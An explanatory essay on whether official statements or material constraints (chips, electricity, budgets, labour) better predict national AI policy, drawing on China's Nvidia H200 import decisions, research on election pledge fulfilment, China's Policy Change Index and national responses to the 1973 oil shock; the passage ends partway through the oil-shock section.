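# Predicting National AI Policy from Energy, Chips, Money and Labour Instead of Official Statements

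## What is being predicted, and from what

National AI policy covers everything a government does to shape how people build, buy and use artificial intelligence. This includes funding data centres, training engineers, allowing or blocking chip sales, and writing rules for companies. Investors, firms and other governments try to forecast these choices using two kinds of evidence. The first is official statements, such as strategy documents, speeches, targets and campaign pledges, in which a government says what it intends. The second is material constraints, which are measurable limits on what a government can do. For AI, the limits that matter most are chips, electricity, money and labour.

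The two can point in opposite directions, as they did in China in 2026. Chinese technology firms were short of AI chips, the processors that do the calculations behind AI models. Yet in early November about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Chinese makers had no chip to match the H200, and the price of a server holding eight of them had roughly tripled in a year. Officials had already asked firms to halt their H200 orders as early as January, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026).

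A forecaster who looked only at the shortage would have expected Beijing to let the chips in, while one who took its talk of self-reliance at face value would have expected roughly what happened. Nvidia has since said that it is "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), so for now the choice is not Beijing's alone. This is only one case, and a government can also announce a project that its grid or treasury cannot support. Which kind of evidence predicts better, and for which part of a policy?

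Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, observe that almost every country now has an AI plan, and that many of these plans copy one general recipe of chips, AI models, generic regulation and compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems). Where plans are the same, a forecaster cannot use them to predict how governments' policies will differ. Private AI funding varies much more than the plans do. In Kerry and Mishra's data for 2014 to 2025, Japan concentrates on robotics and manufacturing, and India on financial and education technology. They trace the pattern to the skills, firms and institutions each country already had. However, these data show where investors put money, and are only indirect evidence of what governments decide.

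A statement also has to name an action that an observer can later check, ideally with an amount and a date. The target of 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028 in Singapore's national strategy qualifies, but a pledge to "lead the world in AI" is too vague to check.

### Four limits and how to measure them

Chips vary widely in power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, usually Nvidia's H100. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected in October 2026 that Chinese firms would be able to use the equivalent of about one million H100s in overseas data centres at the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites that projection and reports that it went out of date within weeks, because on 16 November Washington announced that data centres outside the United States would need a licence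 to serve Chinese clients with significant computing power. A rule like this, which bans the sale of a technology to named countries or buyers or requires a licence for it, is called an export control. Because the limit on one government's chips is often another government's policy, analysts can measure it but should not expect it to stay the same.

Licences are a second measure, and they show the maximum number of chips buyers may obtain rather than the number they hold. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 H200s for each Chinese buyer, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Waiting times and factory loads help in estimating how many chips buyers actually have. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity in November, and buyers such as the AI developer DeepSeek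 faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed.

Any total of computing capacity is rough. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare eight jurisdictions in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* and warn that public sources rarely give a complete inventory of private computing clusters. They add that the presence of a commercial cloud region does not show how many AI chips it holds.

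Electrical power is measured here in megawatts, or millions of watts. At Nvidia's rating of up to 700 watts per chip, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would draw about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. National generation alone is a poor guide, because a country can produce plenty of power and still lack lines and substations where a developer wants to build. The connection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to draw power from the grid, is often a better guide. Analysts measure it in megawatts and years of delay. It tends to overstate demand, because developers can apply in several places for a single project.

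Hong Kong also gives a clear example of a binding constraint, the limit a project reaches first, which makes easing any other limit useless. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August that most of the licensed H200s had to stay in the city, which could not power them. More American licences for chips held there would only have increased the number in storage.

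A plentiful resource can sometimes make up for a scarce one. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Chinese AI chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and that China responded by offering energy subsidies of up to 50% to companies that bought them from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Someone who reads the chip figures without the electricity figures will therefore overestimate China's shortage.

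The standard measures for money are the budget balance (what a government collects minus what it spends, usually as a share of GDP) and the government's borrowing cost, which is the interest rate lenders demand. Private capital also matters because companies pay for much of the AI build-out. Prabhakar and colleagues cite private AI investment in 2024 of $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures leave out state spending, which is a serious omission for China. GDP indicates how much a government could afford to spend, but not how much it spends on AI.

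Labour is the hardest of the four to measure. Analysts can count people of working age, graduates in relevant subjects, unfilled jobs and migrants, but national sources define an "AI job" so differently that Prabhakar and colleagues decline to combine their estimates into a ranking. They also consider more than the engineers who build the systems, because a government that regulates AI needs officials, lawyers and auditors who understand it. A parliament can pass an AI law long before the ministry has the staff to enforce it.

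### Papic's case for constraints

*Geopolitical Alpha* (Papic, 2021) makes the most developed argument for looking at constraints first. Marko Papic followed Europe for the consultancy Stratfor during the euro crisis and later became chief strategist of Clocktower Group, an investment firm in California. He advises investors to study the constraints that leaders cannot avoid and pay little attention to what leaders want, because preferences are "optional and subject to constraints" while constraints are "neither optional nor subject ...".

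The book opens with an example of the method. In May 2010 a hedge fund phoned Papic, ready to sell everything because the president of Germany had resigned. Papic did not know who the president was. He told the fund that his ignorance was a sign that the news did not matter, because the office is ceremonial and its holder could not change what Germany did about its neighbours' debts.

Papic also ranks his constraints, as Blasco (2021) describes in a review of the book. Political constraints come first (the majority a leader commands, the opinion of the average voter, popularity and time in office). Economic and financial constraints come second (deficits, debt, inflation and the currency). Geopolitical constraints, the demands that a country's location places on its foreign policy, come third. Constitutional and legal limits matter only where the others leave a question open, because politicians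 are good at getting round the law.

Papic's list is broader than chips, electricity, money and labour. Money fits his second group. The other three have no heading of their own and would fall under economics, or under geopolitics where a foreign government controls the supply. Domestic politics, his strongest predictor, is not a material limit in the sense used here. If a government drops a data-centre plan because voters oppose it, Papic can fairly count that as a success for his framework, but a forecaster who looked only at electricity supply would have missed it. A test of the four material limits could therefore support only part of what Papic claims, and a poor result would not refute him.

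Papic's favourite example of the difference is Greece in 2015, when the new government of Alexis Tsipras and his finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, fought the country's European creditors over the terms of a third bailout. Many investors feared that Greece would leave the euro. In a CFA Institute interview, *Marko Papic* (2020), Papic grants that the two men may have wanted a confrontation and perhaps even an exit. But the median Greek voter wanted to keep the euro, so "the outcome was clear", he says, and the danger was much smaller than markets believed.

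Papic was right about the outcome, since Tsipras signed the bailout and Greece kept the euro. But first the government called a referendum on the creditors' proposal and campaigned for a No vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that July that about 60% voted No, where polls had pointed to a slim majority. According to Carnegie, Yes voters thought they were deciding whether to stay in the euro, while No voters thought they were rejecting one particular offer and that Europe would soon make another. The result is therefore compatible with Papic's reading of the median voter, but nobody could have predicted the referendum from that reading.

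Pagoulatos and Vlachos (2016) argue in *Mission Impossible or an Absolute Beginner?* that Greece's stalled negotiation, the referendum and the limits on bank withdrawals and transfers that followed reversed a fragile recovery and added two more years of recession. These events mattered to a Greek importer, even though an investor who cared only whether Greece would leave the euro could ignore them.

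Greece also gives some reason to doubt that constraints are measurable. Papic recounts how the new prime minister, George Papandreou, revealed in October 2009 that the budget deficit was 12.7% of GDP, not the 6.7% the previous government had reported. Statisticians later raised the figure to 15.4%. Anyone forecasting Greek policy from official figures in the summer of 2009 would have underestimated this constraint.

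Papic sometimes acknowledges the method's limits. He calls it a framework rather than a theory, "messy" and more art than science, and told the CFA Institute that it works "sometimes but, not always". In *The Time Constraint*, a chapter of the same book, he writes that COVID-19 exposed a blind spot when he underestimated the virus in February 2020 and told clients to hold cash but not to bet on a fall in the market. Blasco notes another exception when a whole society loses touch with reality, because the voters who normally restrain a leader will then push the leader on. Papic concedes that no one can forecast how long that would last.

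The abstract of an August 2022 talk, *Geopolitical alpha ain't where it used to be!* (Papic, 2022), makes the much stronger claim that constraints "always win out in the end" over preferences. Because "in the end" sets no date, the claim can hardly be proved wrong.

### Gallo's objection

In *How to Forecast Policy Decisions*, the political analyst Carlo Gallo agrees that material limits matter. He finds them especially useful for judging campaign promises, since leaders often discover in office that they cannot do what they pledged. But he argues that an analyst cannot identify these limits without knowing what the leader wants.

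He begins with the example of someone who has to cross a busy road to reach the grocer. The road is a constraint on that trip, but not on a trip to the chemist, which is on the near side. A limit is a constraint only relative to a goal, so any forecast from constraints already includes a guess about goals, whether or not the forecaster admits it. Papic's own forecasts include such guesses. In a passage that Blasco quotes, Papic predicts how Beijing would react to American economic pressure by first making a claim about what China's leaders want. He says China's "prime directive" is to escape the middle-income trap, the stage at which developing economies often stall.

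Next, the analyst must decide which goal to assume leaders have. Gallo thinks nearly all leaders put their own hold on power first. Where they must win competitive elections, that goal mostly coincides with national prosperity, so an analyst who assumes that leaders want a healthy economy gets the right forecast for the wrong reason. The same assumption gives the wrong forecast when an authoritarian ruler who controls the media lets the economy suffer because staying in office seems to require it.

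A third difficulty, even if the forecaster has the right goal, is that leaders act on the limits they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. They cannot calculate the consequences of a large decision any better than an analyst can, so they rely on ideology and on subordinates, who in an autocracy often tell them what they want to hear.

Gallo's test case is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He writes that most analysts thought Vladimir Putin was bluffing, because an invasion would bring heavy sanctions, rupture trade with the West and overstretch the army. Russia did suffer these consequences, but the prospect of them did not prevent the invasion. Gallo argues that Putin invaded because he felt his regime was insecure, believed that Ukrainians would not fight for their country and that the West was too weak to unite, and probably had poor information about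 both armies. Gallo concludes that measurable limits may make a good theory of politics, meaning what happens to countries in the long run, but a poor theory of policymaking, meaning what a government decides next.

He reconstructed Putin's motives after the invasion, so his account does not show that anyone studying Putin's preferences in January 2022 would have made a better forecast. The failure of the cost-based forecasts is harder to dismiss.

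Papic had in effect answered part of this before the invasion. He told the CFA Institute in 2020 that ideology and preferences really do matter but are difficult to use. He would weigh everything if he had unlimited time, but since forecasters don't, he thinks they should use the factor that most often predicts best. He also doesn't accept that autocracies need separate treatment. In a later interview with the NZ Herald, he included "authoritarian dictators" among the leaders he considers "far less relevant" than people suppose.

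This is sensible advice on how a busy investor should spend the day, but it doesn't refute Gallo's logical point. It also fits AI policy less well than it fits bond markets. National AI strategies are public and free, while good counts of chips are scarce, so reading the strategies may take less effort than counting the chips. Papic can still say that a public strategy is weak evidence of what a government really wants, and Gallo, who stresses that leaders deceive others about their goals, would have to agree.

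China's compute shortage can't be used to predict whether Beijing will allow chip imports without some knowledge of its goal. If its main aim were to have as much compute as possible this year, the shortage would be a reason to import. If the aim is to stop depending on American suppliers, the shortage is a reason to keep Nvidia out, so that Chinese firms have to buy from Chinese makers.

### Direction, commitment and delivery

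Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "policy" for several things. Direction is what a government tries to do, such as build, buy, restrict or regulate. Commitment is the law, budget line, licence rule or permit that puts the direction into effect. Delivery is what physically or legally exists by the promised date.

American sales of the H200 show how much direction, commitment and delivery can differ. In 2025 Washington changed direction, from barring the chip to permitting sales to approved Chinese customers. It made the commitment through licences. AsiaOne reports that ten firms were approved, and James says each could buy up to 100,000 chips. By early November deliveries to several large internet companies had reached about 10,000 chips each, and then shipments stopped. A forecast that the United States would sell H200s to China would have been right about the direction and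 the commitment, but those companies received only about a tenth of the maximum.

Commitment also needs careful definition. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules, and that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a binding law while carrying no penalty. Their score covers only what policies provide on paper. They use separate data on compute, money and talent to show which commitments a country could feasibly carry out.

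Gallo's distinction suggests where each kind of evidence ought to do well. Statements should be better on direction, where goals decide, and constraints on delivery, where concrete has to set and power has to flow. Commitment could go either way. But this is only a guess, and a government's statements might turn out to be good guides to delivery too, if officials announce only what they already know they can do. Four questions put the guess to the test in each case, from the oil shock of 1973 to Japan's AI law:

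1. What did the official statements imply at the time?
2. What did the constraint data imply at the time?
3. What happened?
4. Which did better on direction, on commitment and on delivery?

A forecaster may use only the figures available at the time, without later corrections. For example, a forecaster gets the Greek deficit as published in the summer of 2009, or the projection of 2.8 million H100s as it stood before the November rules. Both kinds of evidence can be right or wrong about an outcome.

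In the Greek case, the government's statements implied that it would refuse the creditors' terms. It did so for the first half of 2015, so the statements were the better predictor of direction. Papic's constraint, voters' attachment to the euro, implied that the government would give in. It then signed, so the constraint was the better predictor of commitment. But that constraint was political, so the Greek case is not evidence that chips, energy, budgets or labour predict policy.

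Such scoring can be biased if someone chooses the cases after the outcomes are known, because it is easy to unintentionally pick ones that support a favoured theory. It also needs to account for how often governments keep their pledges, because a correct forecast from a statement is impressive only if governments often fail to do what they announce.

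## How often governments do what they say

The best evidence on how often governments keep their word comes from election pledges. It gives forecasters a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) checked over 20,000 pledges that parties made in 57 election campaigns from the 1970s to the 2010s. The campaigns took place in 12 countries (ten in Europe, plus Canada and the United States).

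### What counts as a kept pledge

Thomson and colleagues counted a sentence in a manifesto as a pledge only if it committed the party to a specific action or outcome that an observer could later check. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" did not count. Specialists on each country then compared each pledge with the laws, decrees, budgets and statistics of the government that followed, and graded it as fully, partly or not fulfilled. A party that promised to cut a tax rate from 25% to 20%, and cut it to 23%, had partly fulfilled its pledge.

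When seven researchers graded the same 40 pledges from the same evidence, pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on average. Agreement was lower on what counts as a pledge. When nine researchers marked up part of a Canadian manifesto, the average agreement between pairs was 74%.

The headline rates count partly fulfilled pledges as fulfilled, which makes governments look more reliable than a strict count would. *Governing together in good and bad times* (Thomson and Costello, 2015) reports that Irish governing parties at least partly fulfilled 45% of their 1,783 pledges between 1977 and 2011, but fully fulfilled only 32%. The difference matters for forecasting delivery because a government that promised ten data centres and built two would count as having partly fulfilled its pledge.

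### The rates, and what moves them

Across the 12 countries, parties that entered government fulfilled 61% of their pledges at least partly. François Pétry and Benoît Collette had earlier found a similar average, 63%, across 18 articles on North America and Europe, according to *Connecting Government Announcements and Public Policy* (2019).

These averages hide large differences between countries. British parties governing alone at least partly fulfilled 86% of their pledges, compared with 57% for Dutch parties in coalitions. In the United States, the president's party fulfilled just over 60%. Thomson and colleagues found the highest rates in Canada, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, where single-party governments are common, and lower rates in countries like Germany, Austria and Italy, where coalitions are the norm.

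A draft of their article, which covered 18,743 pledges, compared governments after allowing for other differences between them. A pledge's odds of fulfilment were 66% lower in a majority coalition than in a single-party majority government. Odds here are the chance that a pledge is kept divided by the chance that it is not, so a pledge with an 80% chance under a single-party majority would have about a 58% chance under a majority coalition. Having a majority in parliament made no clear difference to parties that governed alone. These results fit Papic's view that political constraints come first, but power-sharing is not a material limit and cannot be inferred from data on chips or electricity.

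Even a kept pledge can be weak evidence for trusting statements. Some pledges only promise to leave things as they are, and in the same draft governing parties fulfilled 89% of those. Without them, the draft's overall rate falls from 59% to 56%. Pledges by losing parties also often come true. In Ireland, 38% of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, compared with 45% for parties in office. Parties often promise similar things, and governments take popular ideas from their rivals. An Irish forecaster who gave every party's pledges a 40% chance would not have done much worse than one who read only the winners' manifestos.

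Economic growth also matters. In the draft, each additional percentage point of average annual growth raised the odds of fulfilment by about 12%, but the effect disappeared when Thomson and colleagues analysed single-party governments separately. The differences are larger in Ireland, because Irish governments faced both a boom and a collapse. Thomson and Costello estimate that a pledge to cut taxes had a 17% chance of at least partial fulfilment when the economy shrank by 1.3% a year, and a 71% chance when it grew by 9.1%. For pledges that involved neither tax cuts nor extra spending, the chance rose only from 27% to 47%.

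Money limits what governments deliver, and in Ireland it limited promises to cut taxes most. Promises to expand programmes also cost money, but growth did not matter significantly more for them than for other pledges. These studies measure growth over the government's whole term, which nobody knows on the day of the pledge. A forecaster therefore has to predict growth first, and this finding will help only if that prediction is good.

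### Exposure to the world economy

Schneider and Thomson (2023), in *Globalization and Promissory Representation*, used the same data to test whether pledge fulfilment is constrained by how closely a country's economy is tied to the rest of the world, which an analyst can look up in advance. They compared fulfilment of the 7,770 pledges made by parties that reached government with the KOF index, a Swiss measure of economic globalisation. The index ranges in their sample from 40, for a relatively closed economy, to 91, with the United States of the 1970s and 1980s near the bottom and Ireland around 2000 near the top.

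In a conference version of the article, Schneider and Thomson report that a rise of one standard deviation in the index, about 12 points, lowered the odds of fulfilment by 39%. They estimate that a pledge had a 68% chance of at least partial fulfilment in a country one standard deviation below the average, and a 48% chance in a country one standard deviation above it.

One part of the index measures actual flows of trade, investment and lending, and the other measures legal openness, such as low tariffs and investment treaties. Both reduced fulfilment, but the flows had the stronger effect. In a later, stricter test that treated each manifesto as a single observation, only the flows had a statistically clear effect. The two authors take this as a sign that firms and investors, who can lobby or leave, restrict governments more than treaties do. That is plausible, although the index does not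 measure lobbying.

In six countries for which Schneider and Thomson had details of 4,444 pledges, exposure made governments less likely to keep promises to expand programmes or raise taxes, but had no discernible effect on promises to cut either. Subsidies for chip factories and public supercomputers are programme expansions, so promises of them should probably be discounted more than promises of cuts. This is an extrapolation, since the data stop in the 2010s and include almost nothing about AI.

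Their case study shows how such a pledge fails. In 2010 the British Conservatives promised to cut net migration (arrivals minus departures) to below 100,000 a year. People who helped prepare the pledge told the researchers that party leaders sincerely thought they could meet the target. In office, the party capped skilled migration from outside the European Union and set a minimum income for people bringing in a foreign spouse. Net migration fell a little, then rose again after 2012, and never came close to the target. EU law let citizens of other member states move to Britain freely, and employers wanted the workers. A forecaster who believed the pledge would have foreseen the attempt to cut migration but not its failure. Schneider and Thomson picked this case because it ended in a broken promise, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

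Schneider and Thomson found no link between a country's exposure and the number of pledges in 160 party manifestos from ten countries, even though parties in exposed countries can expect to struggle to deliver. Parties in more exposed countries made slightly more promises to expand programmes. This counts against the idea that official statements are good guides to delivery because officials announce only what they know they can do. At least when they write manifestos, parties promise what their supporters want. They may protect themselves in other ways, such as using vague language, which a count of checkable pledges leaves out. The publisher's summary of a 2026 book by Schneider and Thomson describes parties "shifting their rhetoric to manage voter expectations".

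A forecaster who relies on statements should lower the estimate when a country is highly exposed to the world economy, because the party's pledges do not already allow for that exposure. But parties in highly exposed countries still kept 48% of their pledges, so a forecaster who relied on constraints and predicted that the world economy would block each pledge would have been wrong nearly as often as right.

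### The Policy Change Index for China

China has no competitive elections and therefore no record of campaign pledges kept and broken. Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, looked for another official source and chose the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party. Senior officials set subjects for its editorials and approve the important ones, and part of the paper's job is to prepare the public for what the leadership plans. If the subjects on its front page change, policy may be about to change too. Their Policy Change Index measures this for each quarter from 1951 to early 2019, using about 1.9 million articles. It works as follows:

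1. For a given quarter, take all the articles from the previous five years.
2. Use 80% of them to train a neural network that guesses whether an article appeared on the front page, from its text and from details such as its length.
3. Score the network's guesses on the remaining 20%.
4. Score its guesses on the articles of the new quarter.
5. Subtract one score from the other and ignore the sign. The result is the index.

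Only about 12% of the articles ran on the front page, so a network that always predicted "no" would be right 88% of the time without having learnt anything. Chan and Zhong therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the network's front-page predictions that were right) and recall (the share of real front-page articles that it found). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A network that always predicted "no" would score zero because it would find no front-page articles. If a network scored 0.70 on the old articles and 0.50 on the new ones, the index would be 0.20.

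A fall in the score usually means editors have begun to promote new subjects. In early 2004, a network trained on articles from five years of market reform failed to identify front-page stories about rural support, social safety nets and state-owned firms as front-page material. In October 2005 the government launched social policies under the slogan "Socialist Harmonious Society", and market reform slowed.

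A rise in the score can also signal a policy change, so the index treats rises and falls alike. Between 1988 and 1992, reformers and conservatives in the leadership disagreed, the front page was inconsistent, and the network trained on those years performed badly. In early 1993 its guesses suddenly improved because reformist articles were reaching the front page more consistently. A broad programme of market reforms followed that November.

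Chan and Zhong compared the index with major policy changes that historians of China's economy largely agree on. The main ones they discuss are these:

| Event | Did the index jump beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward, 1958 | Yes |
| Cultural Revolution, 1966 | No, Mao kept his plans secret |
| Start of market reforms, 1978 | Yes |
| Tiananmen crackdown and pause in reform, 1989 | No, and not afterwards either |
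| Faster reform, 1993 | Yes |
| Slower reform, 2004–05 | Yes |
| Stimulus of four trillion yuan, 2008 | No, it answered a sudden crisis |

Four out of seven is respectable for a method that needs no knowledge of Chinese. The index failed in the other three cases because it detects only changes that leaders want to prepare the public for. It cannot detect a secret purge, a subject that the *People's Daily* avoids, or a response to an outside shock. In the autumn of 2008, for example, the state of the world's banks gave better warning of the stimulus than the newspaper did.

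Seven events are too few to establish a success rate, however. Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms, but they matched jumps to events by comparing them on a chart, already knowing the history. Hindsight also affects the content of the forecasts, because they worked out what each jump was about by sorting samples of articles into topics using their own judgement, years after the policy had changed. The networks also had indirect access to later articles, because they relied on a numerical representation of word meanings that other researchers had built from *People's Daily* articles up to 2017. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because Chan and Zhong have published their code but cannot release the newspaper data.

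Chan and Zhong made one forecast before the event. Their index rose in early 2018 and again in early 2019, during the trade dispute with the United States, and the articles behind the rises favoured industrial policy and state-owned firms. They concluded that Beijing was unlikely to make credible commitments to the structural changes that Washington wanted. In the trade deal of January 2020, China made promises on intellectual property but left its subsidies and state firms largely alone, so the forecast was mostly right. One forecast made in advance is stronger evidence than several explanations made afterwards, but a single case cannot show how reliable the method is.

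### Speeches, laws and budgets

Newspapers and manifestos come early in policymaking. The American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner have studied later stages by sorting government activity into topics and measuring how much attention or money every topic gets each year. They found a great many tiny yearly changes, few moderate ones and some enormous ones, whereas governments that adjusted smoothly to events would produce a bell curve. The pattern they found is stronger for laws than for legislative hearings, and strongest for budgets. Later studies of Belgium and Denmark found much the same.

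Jones and Baumgartner explain this by institutional friction, the difficulty of getting a decision through. A president can add a subject to a speech in an afternoon, but a law has to get through committees and votes, and a new budget line usually takes money from someone who will object. Pressure to change the budget therefore builds until it is strong enough to produce a large change at once.

For most programmes in most years, then, last year's budget is a better guide to next year's than anything a minister says. But an investor or a foreign government mainly wants to know about the rare big jumps. A speech might be an early sign of one, but friction research measures the size of the changes, not which speeches come before them. There is some evidence of a link over longer periods. *Connecting Government Announcements and Public Policy* cites work by Hofferbert and Budge, who found that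 party platforms correlate with later spending priorities, even in the United States, where parties are supposed to be weak.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and the listener cannot check it when it arrives. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. The more their interests differ, the vaguer a message has to be for the listener to believe it.

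Suppose a ministry knows how much computing capacity its country will need, while companies know only that the figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Companies want to build exactly what is needed, but the ministry wants them to build 10 more. They cannot trust a precise figure, because the ministry would inflate it. They can trust an announcement of "low" or "high" if both sides understand that the dividing line is 30. On hearing "low" they build 15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "high" they build 65. If the need is exactly 30, the ministry wants them to build 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two announcements. It prefers to say "low" if the need is below 30 and "high" if it is above, so it gains nothing by lying. If the ministry wanted companies to build 25 more than needed, they could not believe any announcement.

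When a government benefits from being believed and faces no penalty for missing a target, an exact target is not necessarily better evidence of what it will do than a vague one. But observers can check a number with a date, so someone may later punish the government for missing it.

A costly signal is a statement or action whose cost would deter someone who did not mean it. The political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways for a government to send one. It can sink costs by spending money it will not get back, as when it pays for a substation before any data centre has signed up. Or it can tie its hands by making a public promise that will hurt it if it backs down. Election pledges are the second type, since Schneider and Thomson cite several studies in which voters punished governments for breaking them. Voters in an autocracy cannot do this, but a newspaper's front page is still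 a costly signal, because space is limited and mistakes are dangerous for editors. Chan and Zhong recount that Mao removed the editor-in-chief of the *People's Daily* in 1957 after he declined to promote some of Mao's speeches.

German coalition agreements give a rough idea of how much more often governments keep promises that required concessions. Parties negotiate these agreements after an election, and a party usually has to concede something to get a promise included. The foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018) counted 188 checkable promises in the 2013 agreement and found that the government had kept 64% completely and another 15% partly. For the 2018 agreement, which listed 294 projects, SGI's *To what extent can the government achieve its own policy objectives?* gives 73% and 5%. Both totals are close to 80%, well above the 57% for the manifesto pledges of Dutch coalition parties. The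 comparison is not entirely fair, because negotiators already know who will govern and roughly how much money there is, while parties writing manifestos do not. Still, a forecaster can use the higher rate without knowing whether the concessions or the better information explain it.

Most national AI strategies take little effort or money to publish, and governments risk little by missing the targets because few voters will remember them. A strategy that repeats the recipe Kerry and Mishra found in so many countries probably deserves less trust than the 61% for election pledges would suggest, unless it comes with a budget line funded by taking money from another programme.

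## The 1973 oil shock: one shortage, different policies

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States for supporting Israel in the Yom Kippur War. The price of oil had nearly quadrupled by the end of the year. Every oil-importing country faced the higher price at once, so researchers can treat the shock as a natural experiment and compare how countries responded. If material constraints alone decided policy, countries in similar positions should have responded in similar ways.

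Some countries were much more exposed than others. The simplest measure of exposure is net energy imports, the share of its energy that a country has to get from abroad. In the table below, the import figures for France, Japan and Germany come from IndexMundi's pages of those names, which reproduce International Energy Agency (IEA) data. The American figure comes from Clark's *The West and the energy crisis of 1973-8*. The oil columns draw on Duffield (2012), in *The Return of Energy Insecurity in the Developed Democracies*.

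| Country | Net energy imports, 1973 | Oil's share of energy use, 1973 | Change in oil use by 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 91% | 78% | down nearly 25% |
| France | 75% | over 67% | down 33% |
| West Germany | 49% | 57% | down nearly 25% |
| United States | 17% | over 45% | down 12% |

The German import figure may include East Germany, which ran largely on its own coal, so West Germany's was probably higher.

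The United States was the least exposed and cut its oil use least, as a forecaster working from constraints would expect. The other countries fit that expectation less well. Japan depended on imports more than France did but made a smaller cut, and West Germany, which had plenty of coal, cut about as much as Japan. Britain, which Duffield also covers, cut its oil use by more than 30% even though new North Sea fields were about to make it self-sufficient in oil.

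### France and the Messmer plan

France had less coal than its neighbours and had lost its main source of natural gas when Algeria became independent. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced on television that the country would turn to nuclear power. According to Energy Monitor, he wanted 44 new plants under way within seven years and 120 running by 2000. The Economist's *If nuclear power had taken off* gives higher numbers, 80 within a decade and 170 by 2000, but it is a "what if" history. The lower figures are safer for judging the plan and more favourable to Messmer.

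According to Chalmers's *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*, the national electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered 16 reactors that same year. Construction began in the 1970s on 37 of the reactors still running today, so France came close to the seven-year figure. The number in operation rose from 15 to 55 during the 1980s, and by the end of that decade they produced roughly three-quarters of French electricity. Duffield finds that nuclear power's share of all the energy France used, including fuel for cars and heating, rose from under 2% in 1973 to nearly 18% in 1983 and 36% in 1993.

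France could build this quickly partly because one company, EDF, made most of the decisions. It ran the grid, controlled the engineering and kept a list of screened sites. The state owned it, but the Ministry of Finance did not dictate to it, according to LSE's *Pricing power* (2023). EDF's engineer-economists moved back and forth between the company and the government's planning commission, so the people who wrote the plan often knew the people who would carry it out.

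Histories of the programme usually describe EDF as borrowing with the state's backing. Invention & Technology, an American magazine, instead attributes the funding to yearly payments from the national budget, which would have spared EDF the interest. Either way, the state carried the risk, and EDF did not have to persuade private investors that each plant would pay for itself.

EDF also built one basic design, the pressurised water reactor, under licence from the American company Westinghouse. It usually saved improvements for the next series instead of changing plants already under construction. Suppliers could therefore invest in specialised factories, including a forging press that made four or five identical reactor shells a year. Chalmers reports that a reactor took about six years to build and, before interest, cost a third to a half as much as a new American one.

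Opponents had few chances to slow the work. EDF, the atomic energy commission and other government experts settled safety standards among themselves, in near-total secrecy. Until 1979 EDF did not have to assess the environmental impact of individual sites.

The longer-range part of the plan failed. France ended up with 58 reactors of this type, fewer than half of the 120 Messmer wanted by 2000. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, blames official forecasts that greatly overestimated electricity demand. The overestimate was clear by the end of the 1970s, but EDF cancelled no orders, and France was left with more capacity than it needed.

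### The United States and Project Independence

On 7 November 1973 President Richard Nixon announced Project Independence, pledging that by 1980 the country would be "able to meet America's energy needs from America's own energy resources" (Nixon 1973, *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*). He invoked the Apollo moon landings and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and said he had ordered more funding than the Manhattan Project had received. Just before the pledge, he made a weaker statement that would have been very hard to check, saying the country would have "developed the potential" to do without foreign energy.

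U.S. imports instead rose for most of the decade. The table takes its net energy figures from the U.S. Department of Energy and its oil figures from two tables by the department's statistics office, the Energy Information Administration (EIA): *U.S. Crude Oil and Petroleum Products Imports from All Countries* (2008) and *Total U.S. Total Crude Oil and Petroleum Products Imports From OPEC Countries* (2008). OPEC is the group of exporting countries that had raised the price.

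| American imports | 1973 | 1977 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net energy (quadrillion British thermal units, a measure of heat) | 12.6 | 17.9 | 12.1 |
| Oil (million barrels a day) | 6.3 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Oil from OPEC countries (million barrels a day) | 3.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 |

Net imports supplied 35% of the oil Americans used in 1973, according to EESI's *Changing Energy Trends*, and 46.5% in 1977, according to EIA's *Measuring Dependence on Imported Oil*. In the year the United States was supposed to be self-sufficient in energy, its net energy imports were 4% below their 1973 level.

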